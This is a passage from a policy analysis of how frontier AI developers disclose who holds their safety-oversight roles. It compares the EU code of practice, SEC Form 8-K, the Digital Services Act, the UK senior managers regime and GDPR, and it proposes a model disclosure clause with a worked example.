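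The structure also kept changing. The disputed reorganisation of the preparedness team came at the end of July, and in mid-August Axios cited a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" of the teams that oversee alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models. A company can reasonably wait a few weeks for such changes to settle before it rewrites a formal document, but still waiting in December would be much harder to defend.

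The reorganisation became public about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, but this timing gives OpenAI little protection if the arrangement continued after that date. On July 31, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a statement on how it had strengthened its approach to safety and security in line with the EU framework.

#### The same question at Anthropic

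The arrangements at Anthropic, another signatory, deserve the same test. Jared Kaplan was its chief science officer when he became Responsible Scaling Officer. The first job may well include responsibility for research, and the oversight duty in the second sounds like monitoring. But Anthropic has a separate compliance framework and may have given the monitoring duty in it to someone with no part in research. As with OpenAI, the overlap is a reason to ask the company but isn't evidence of a breach.

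### Guidance on Commitment 8

The AI Office can issue guidance on the code, and signatories have agreed to read the chapter in line with that guidance. The closest thing to such guidance so far is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), an October 28 report by the department that includes the AI Office. It analyses how to interpret Commitment 8, focusing on Measure 8.1 "because the need for clarification is greatest here". It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist for companies.

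The report's abstract describes it as answering a research question and calls its results recommendations. That reads more like a study than official guidance, so a tracker should be careful about citing it as the AI Office's position. It should still be the first place to look for a view on whether a vice-president belongs to the management body, or whether a monitoring executive may report to the head of research. According to the abstract, the analysis also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that lawyers should read an EU rule so that it has a practical effect. An argument from *effet utile* would count against giving the monitor a title but no independence.

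The signatories also meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises the July 17 meeting, held a week after the news about OpenAI. It covers monitoring models after release, copyright, and clauses that let a company accept more risk because a competitor has released something unsafe. It doesn't mention Commitment 8, but a short summary could leave out a topic that was discussed.

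The AI Office told signatories to use those clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic's voluntary policy already has one such safeguard, required approval by its board and trust.

The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, so the first review would be due by about July 2027. Anyone who wants Measure 8.1 to require named role-holders could propose that change then.

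### What the regulator learns and what the public learns

Commitment 10 covers what signatories must publish, and it is much weaker than their duties to the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, a company must publish a summary of its framework, and of updates, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove material to protect sensitive commercial information or to avoid undermining its safeguards. It needn't publish the summary if all its models are at least as safe as an accepted reference model.

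The measure specifies some contents for the public summary of a model report, but none for the summary of a framework. A signatory could therefore leave out the whole description of who is responsible for what, without having to argue that an officer's job is a commercial secret. There is also no deadline for publishing an update.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that a group of European Parliament members accused the Commission of allowing last-minute removals of provisions on public transparency. Developers have a reasonable case for some confidentiality, since a framework can reveal security measures and plans for future models, but that case is weak for withholding which executive monitors risk.

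SB 53 partly fills the gap for OpenAI, which uses the Frontier Governance Framework for both California and the EU. California's 30-day rule applies to that document regardless of what Measure 10.2 would allow.

The AI Office has several other ways to learn about safety roles:

- Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the office a report that describes how it decided to proceed. For its most capable models it must usually update the report at least every six months.
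- Signatories must keep track of "key decisions" in their risk management and provide this information on request.
- The office can use its formal powers to ask who holds a role and since when.

| Change | What the AI Office receives without asking | What it could obtain by asking | What the public receives under the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of holder | Nothing, unless the framework names the person | The new holder's name and start date | Nothing |
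| Vacancy | Possibly a hint in the next model report | Who covered the duty, and any assessment of the gap | Nothing |
| Change of role | The updated framework and changelog, if the old description no longer holds | The reasons and the people involved | Possibly a revised summary |

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office still cannot see the judgements behind safety claims, such as a company's decision to stop testing, because providers don't have to disclose them as decisions. This seems slightly too strong for signatories, who must explain release decisions and keep track of key ones. But a company can describe how it made a decision without identifying who disagreed, and a unit with a few dozen staff can't ask about everything.

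The AI Office will keep most of what it learns confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act covers signatories' information and requires the authorities to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain under the Act, including trade secrets. EU residents can request documents from the Commission, but the access rules have an exception for commercial interests, and a developer would probably invoke it for an unredacted framework. If the office says nothing about a reorganisation, outsiders therefore can't tell whether it received an updated framework within days or never received one.

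Measure 8.3 gives some protection to employees who tell the authorities about a problem, by listing the absence of retaliation against them as one sign of a healthy risk culture. Like SB 53's protection, it doesn't cover employees who tell journalists or trackers.

A tracker can ask a signatory which executive is responsible for "systemic risk support and monitoring" under Measure 8.1 of the code, and whether that person also manages research or product development. The company has no duty to reply, but it should already have the answer in a document written for the AI Office.

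## Officer disclosure rules in other fields and what an AI rule would need to say

In the United States, a company listed on a stock exchange must announce within days that its chief executive is leaving. Banks in Britain and large online platforms in the EU must give their regulators the names of certain senior staff. Legislators did not write these rules for AI safety roles, but the US rule already applies to several AI developers, and the British and EU rules show what an AI rule would need to specify.

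### Which departures a listed company must report

Listed companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K, which anyone can read on the SEC's website. Item 5.02 covers directors and senior officers. A company generally has four business days after the event to file, according to the law firm Weil's checklist, *Form 8-K Triggering Events* (2025).

For departures, Item 5.02 covers every director, the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and any "named executive officer". That term normally means the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other highest-paid executive officers. Posner explains in *Reminder*, a note for the law firm Cooley, that whether someone is a named executive officer depends on the company's most recent filing on executive pay, so someone promoted since that filing may not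 count yet.

The duty is narrower for appointments. A company must report a new director or a new holder of one of the top posts, but it doesn't have to report an appointment to another highly paid job. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2017) notes that a company can sometimes delay the form on a new officer, chiefly when it is planning its own public announcement.

When an officer resigns, the four days start when the officer gives notice of a decision to leave, so the public often hears before the officer's last day at work. The company must disclose the resignation and its date, but not the reason. If a director resigns over a disagreement with the company, however, the company must describe the disagreement. Audit Analytics' *CEO and CFO Departures*, a study of filings from 2016 to 2018, found that the amount companies disclose varies greatly, particularly for departures.

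If a chief financial officer temporarily hands the job to a colleague, SEC staff expect the company to report both a departure and an appointment, and to report two more changes when the officer returns.

These rules usually don't cover a safety lead. The post isn't one of those listed in Item 5.02, and its holder is unlikely to be among the best-paid executive officers. OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, advertised at $555,000 a year plus equity, would probably earn far less than they do. Even if a safety role-holder is a named executive officer, the rules may cover them only in another capacity. If Jared Kaplan gave up the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) but stayed on as Anthropic's chief science officer, the company would probably have nothing to report.

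The chief executive, who has a say in release decisions at both companies, is an important exception. Anthropic would have four business days to report that Dario Amodei was stepping down, though it wouldn't have to mention the Risk Reports he approves.

Item 5.02 partly covers board committees. When a board appoints a new director, the company must also report which committees the director is expected to join. But Anthropic's trustees choose directors and are not directors themselves. At least one member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits on the board of its nonprofit and only observes the board of its business. If the business is the entity that lists its shares, Item 5.02 may not apply to that member's committee seat.

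Under Item 8.01, a company can voluntarily report anything else it thinks investors would want to know, with no general deadline. Staying silent about a safety officer's exit isn't normally securities fraud. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held, in *Macquarie v. Moab*, that the SEC's main antifraud rule for statements to investors covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A company that told investors its safety officer approves every model, when the post was empty, would face much greater legal risk than one that had never mentioned the post.

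A search for these reports should also cover quarterly and annual reports, because a company can usually disclose an event there instead of on the separate form if the event falls within the four business days before that filing. SEC (2017) staff guidance addresses this case.

### What a company must say about its executives

Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for what filings must contain, is more useful for finding out who holds a role than for learning that the holder has changed. Item 401(b), which Deloitte's *Subpart 229.400* reproduces, requires a company to list its executive officers and give "all positions and offices" each has held at the company and the period of service.

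If Anthropic treats Kaplan as an executive officer, this wording is a good reason to list his RSO post alongside his job as chief science officer. However, Anthropic could argue that RSO is a duty under a voluntary policy and not an "office".

Item 401(c) covers "significant employees", people below executive rank who make or are expected to make significant contributions to the business. Olshan's *Practice Pointers for Better Disclosure of Director and Executive Officer Professional Biographies* notes that the rule lists research scientists as an example. A head of preparedness could well qualify, especially at a company that uses safety as a selling point to investors.

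But Item 401(c) exempts companies that were already filing regular reports with the SEC, so in practice it applies when a company first sells shares to the public. A developer might have to identify its safety lead in that first filing and then never mention the person again. Companies list their executive officers every year, and Olshan notes that the annual report should list those in office when the company files it. A tracker can therefore confirm each year who holds a role, at least for people senior enough to be listed.

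Directors and executive officers of listed companies also have to file a public statement of their share ownership, Form 3, which has a space for the person's title. Later forms in the series have a box to tick when the person no longer has to file. Both entries can show whether a company regards someone as an executive officer, but neither shows whether a safety duty has moved.

### Which AI developers these rules bind

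Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined them in June 2026. Jewett and Hill (2026), in *SpaceX Set for IPO, Banking on Faith in Elon Musk*, gave June 12 as its first day of trading on Nasdaq.

Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, more than SpaceX's $75 billion. Item 5.02 therefore applied to Anthropic for only the last few weeks before December 2026. A change of RSO between October 2024 and the offering would not have triggered it, whatever the officer's rank.

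OpenAI isn't publicly traded. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that it had submitted preliminary paperwork confidentially to the SEC by June 8. In November, Barmann wrote in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (2026) that OpenAI had put off its offering, probably until 2027. The SEC requires companies that file confidentially to publish the filing at least 15 days before they start marketing the shares to investors. OpenAI's published filing will be the first chance to see whether it names its head of safety or its Head of Preparedness among its executives or significant employees.

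No filing by Anthropic or SpaceX is known to identify anyone as holding a safety role. The cover of SpaceX's registration statement names Elon Musk as chief executive, and the management section of each filing is the place to check for anyone else.

Anthropic's filing does help outsiders identify conflicts of interest. Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Kaplan, are initially the only members of a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, though not on the directors whom the trust elects. If Kaplan is still RSO, one of the two people who approve Anthropic's Risk Reports also belongs to the group with voting control. An outsider would want to know about this interest, though it doesn't show that Kaplan's judgement is compromised, and a founder may be freer than an ordinary employee to block a release. Anthropic disclosed it because securities law required the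 company to describe who controls it.

### Rules for platforms, banks and data protection

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. A senior manager who reports directly to the management body must lead it. This manager's tasks include making sure that the company identifies and reduces systemic risks, which is quite close to an AI safety role. The company must give the manager's name and contact details to the European Commission and a national regulator, and it can't remove the manager without the management body's approval. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all run platforms that fall under the article, so they already have to give regulators the name of such an officer.

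Article 41 sets no deadline for sending a new name and doesn't require anyone to publish it. The duty to supply the name presumably continues when the head of compliance changes, but a company could argue about how soon it has to act.

Britain's senior managers regime is much stricter. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament wanted to be able to hold individual bankers responsible for failures in their own areas. A firm now needs a regulator's approval before someone takes up a senior management function, such as chief risk officer or head of compliance. The application includes a statement of what the person will be responsible for.

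When a senior manager stops performing their function, the firm has seven business days to notify the regulator. It must do so sooner if the person was dismissed or is suspected of misconduct. The Financial Conduct Authority keeps a public register of senior managers' names, functions and dates.

The British rules also traditionally let someone cover for an absent senior manager for up to 12 weeks without approval, if the absence was temporary or unforeseen. In July 2025 the regulators proposed relaxing this so that firms would have 12 weeks to apply for approval. The current handbook would show whether that change took effect.

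The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. Under Article 37(7), they must publish the officer's contact details and send them to the data protection authority. According to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the published details needn't include a name, but organisations should give the name to the authority. Many organisations publish only a shared email address, which stays the same when the officer changes, so the public can't tell who the officer is or whether the post is filled.

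| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see the name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 5.02 | Departure of a director or top officer; most appointments to those posts | Four business days | SEC and the public | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Having a head of compliance | None stated | European Commission and national regulator | Not under this article |
| UK senior managers regime | Taking up or giving up a senior management function | Approval before starting; seven business days after stopping | Financial regulator | Yes, on a register |
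| GDPR, Article 37(7) | Having a data protection officer | None stated | Data protection authority and the public | Only if the organisation chooses |

For all three European rules, legislators created the post, or at least defined its function, before they required companies to report who held it, so a company can't avoid the requirement by writing "senior leaders" in a policy document. AI law mostly lacks this first step.

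### A model clause for AI safety roles

No published proposal for exactly this kind of rule is known. The nearest proposals concern how developers should organise themselves. In 2023 the governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that AI developers should adopt the "three lines of defence" common in banking, which separate the people who take risks from those who monitor them and those who audit both. Measure 8.1 of the EU code of practice follows a similar pattern. Neither would have developers tell the public who holds a post.

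A short clause could add that. This draft borrows from each of the four rules and uses SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer.

1. A large frontier developer must assign two duties to named people: approving its assessment of the severe risks from each frontier model, and monitoring whether it follows its safety framework. These people are its responsible officers. One person may hold both duties.
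2. Within five business days after a responsible officer takes up or gives up a duty, or the duty or the officer's reporting line changes, the developer must give the regulator the officer's name, the duty and the date of the change.
3. Within ten business days after the change, the developer must publish the same facts on a web page that also keeps earlier entries. It need not give a reason.
4. If nobody holds a duty, the developer must report and publish the vacancy by the same deadlines. Anyone who takes over the duty for the time being is an interim officer, and paragraphs 2 and 3 apply. An interim appointment lasts no more than 90 days unless the regulator extends it.
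5. If a responsible officer is temporarily absent for no more than 30 days, the developer need only tell the regulator who is covering.
6. At the request of the developer or the officer, the regulator may allow the developer to withhold a name from the public if publishing it would put someone in danger. The developer must still publish whether the post is filled and since when.
7. The developer must give the regulator, but need not publish, the names of the members of any committee that advises a responsible officer.

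An AI rule would need to trigger disclosure on the day a safety duty changes hands, because people can give up a safety role without leaving the company, as Aleksander Mądry did at OpenAI. Form 8-K triggers disclosure earlier, when an officer gives notice of resignation. That makes sense for investors, who may trade on the news, but for a safety role it would also produce notices about resignations that the officer later withdraws.

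The extra five days before publication give the regulator time to consider a request under paragraph 6. Ten business days is normally 14 calendar days, which is still shorter than any plausible estimate of how long it took the public to learn that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stopped being Head of Preparedness.

The 90-day limit on interim appointments might have mattered at OpenAI in 2026. If Saachi Jain took over the monitoring duty as interim head of safety systems on July 10, the appointment would have expired on October 8. By then OpenAI would have had to make it permanent, choose someone else or ask the regulator for more time. Outsiders would have known which option OpenAI chose, something they still don't know as of December.

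This rule only requires disclosure, so it wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a model while a post is vacant. Whether the developer may do that depends on its framework and the laws that make the framework binding. A legislature could ban such releases, but then a resignation could halt a company's releases, and the fight over the bill would be about that rather than who holds the post.

### One vacancy under the clause

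Suppose the clause is in force in 2027 and applies to Norfield, the imaginary developer. Hill, the Model Risk Officer, leaves on Monday, March 1, and nobody takes over. On April 5 Norfield appoints a colleague, Osei, as interim officer. Dunn becomes the permanent officer on June 1.

| Date of change | What happens | Regulator must know by | Public must know by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Hill leaves and the post is vacant | March 8 | March 15 |
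| April 5 | Osei becomes interim officer | April 12 | April 19 |
| June 1 | Dunn takes over | June 8 | June 15 |

The vacancy lasts 35 days, and the public learns of it three weeks before it ends. That leaves time for a journalist or legislator to ask who is approving Norfield's models. If Norfield released a model on March 3, the public would learn only afterwards, under the clause, that the post had been vacant that day.

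Under the British deadline, the regulator would have been told by March 10. Under the GDPR, the public might have learned nothing, because Norfield could have kept the same email address throughout. If Norfield were a listed company and Hill were a named executive officer who gave notice on February 8, Norfield would have had to file a Form 8-K by February 12, 17 days before Hill left. That filing would have covered Hill's departure, but Norfield wouldn't have had to disclose that the post was empty or, later, that Osei was filling it.

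Osei's interim term could have lasted until July 4. If Norfield had appointed Osei on March 4 instead, the vacancy would have ended before either reporting deadline, and the public page could have shown Hill's exit and Osei's arrival together. The record would still show three days with no officer, which hardly anyone should worry about unless Norfield released something during that time.

### Objections to mandatory disclosure

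Publishing a name can expose someone to harassment. A person who can hold up the release of a powerful model might also interest criminals or a foreign intelligence service. Paragraph 6 covers the most serious cases, and a legislature that found the risk too high in general could delete paragraph 3 and require notice only to the regulator, as the Digital Services Act does. The extra exposure is small for someone like Kaplan, whom Anthropic has already named, but larger for an interim officer several levels down who has never had a public role. Some people might refuse the job for that reason, and the clause does not fully solve this problem.

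The risk of poaching is a weaker objection. Rivals already know who does safety work at other companies, and OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic without a public register. Candidates who saw a published vacancy could still ask for more money, because they would know the developer was under pressure to fill the post. But companies advertise these jobs themselves, so they don't seem to fear this much.

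Privacy matters most when someone leaves because of illness or a dismissal. The clause requires disclosure of the departure but not the reason, as Form 8-K does for officers. Since listed companies vary in how much they explain, a bare notice wouldn't by itself suggest that something had gone wrong. Paragraph 5 also keeps a short illness off the public page. But a three-month absence would show up as an interim appointment, and people would guess at the cause, as they do when a listed company's finance chief takes leave.

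If a notice omits the reason for a departure, outsiders can't tell from it whether an officer retired or resigned after refusing to approve a model. The rule on directors who resign over a disagreement suggests a remedy, which is to let a departing officer send the regulator a confidential statement. Requiring the developer to publish its own account of a dispute seems less useful, since its lawyers would probably write it.

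People could also misread ordinary turnover. OpenAI's departures in the summer of 2026 were open to two interpretations. Axios reported that strategy explained the company's recent personnel changes better than the industry's general churn did, and in the same article described a "spate of departures" from the safety and alignment teams. A register wouldn't prevent newspapers from exaggerating routine handovers, but it would show which exits involved a safety duty and how long each holder had served. After a few years it would also show what normal turnover looks like, which nobody outside the companies knows now.

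Developers might respond to a disclosure rule by leaving their safety posts undefined, and SB 53 already gives them an incentive to do so. Paragraph 1 would prevent this, because the law itself would define the two duties and require someone to hold each of them. A developer could still choose a figurehead who signs whatever the head of product decides. The British regime counters this by making senior managers personally answerable for their areas, with fines and bans for those who fail to take reasonable steps. This clause doesn't make anyone personally answerable, so it would be easier to evade.

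In the United States, a developer might also challenge the clause as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A name, a duty and a date are plain facts, so a court would probably be more sympathetic to this clause, particularly the part that involves only the regulator.

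Reporting a change of safety officer takes only a few lines on a web page and an email to an office that already receives longer documents from the same company. A developer could correctly object that this wouldn't make a model safer, since knowing that one officer replaced another doesn't show whether either was any good, and that regulators with few staff have better things to ask for, such as test results. The case for telling the regulator still seems strong, because after an accident it needs to know at once who approved the model. The case for telling the public is good for people who can approve a model or hold one back, but poor for members of a committee that only advises them.
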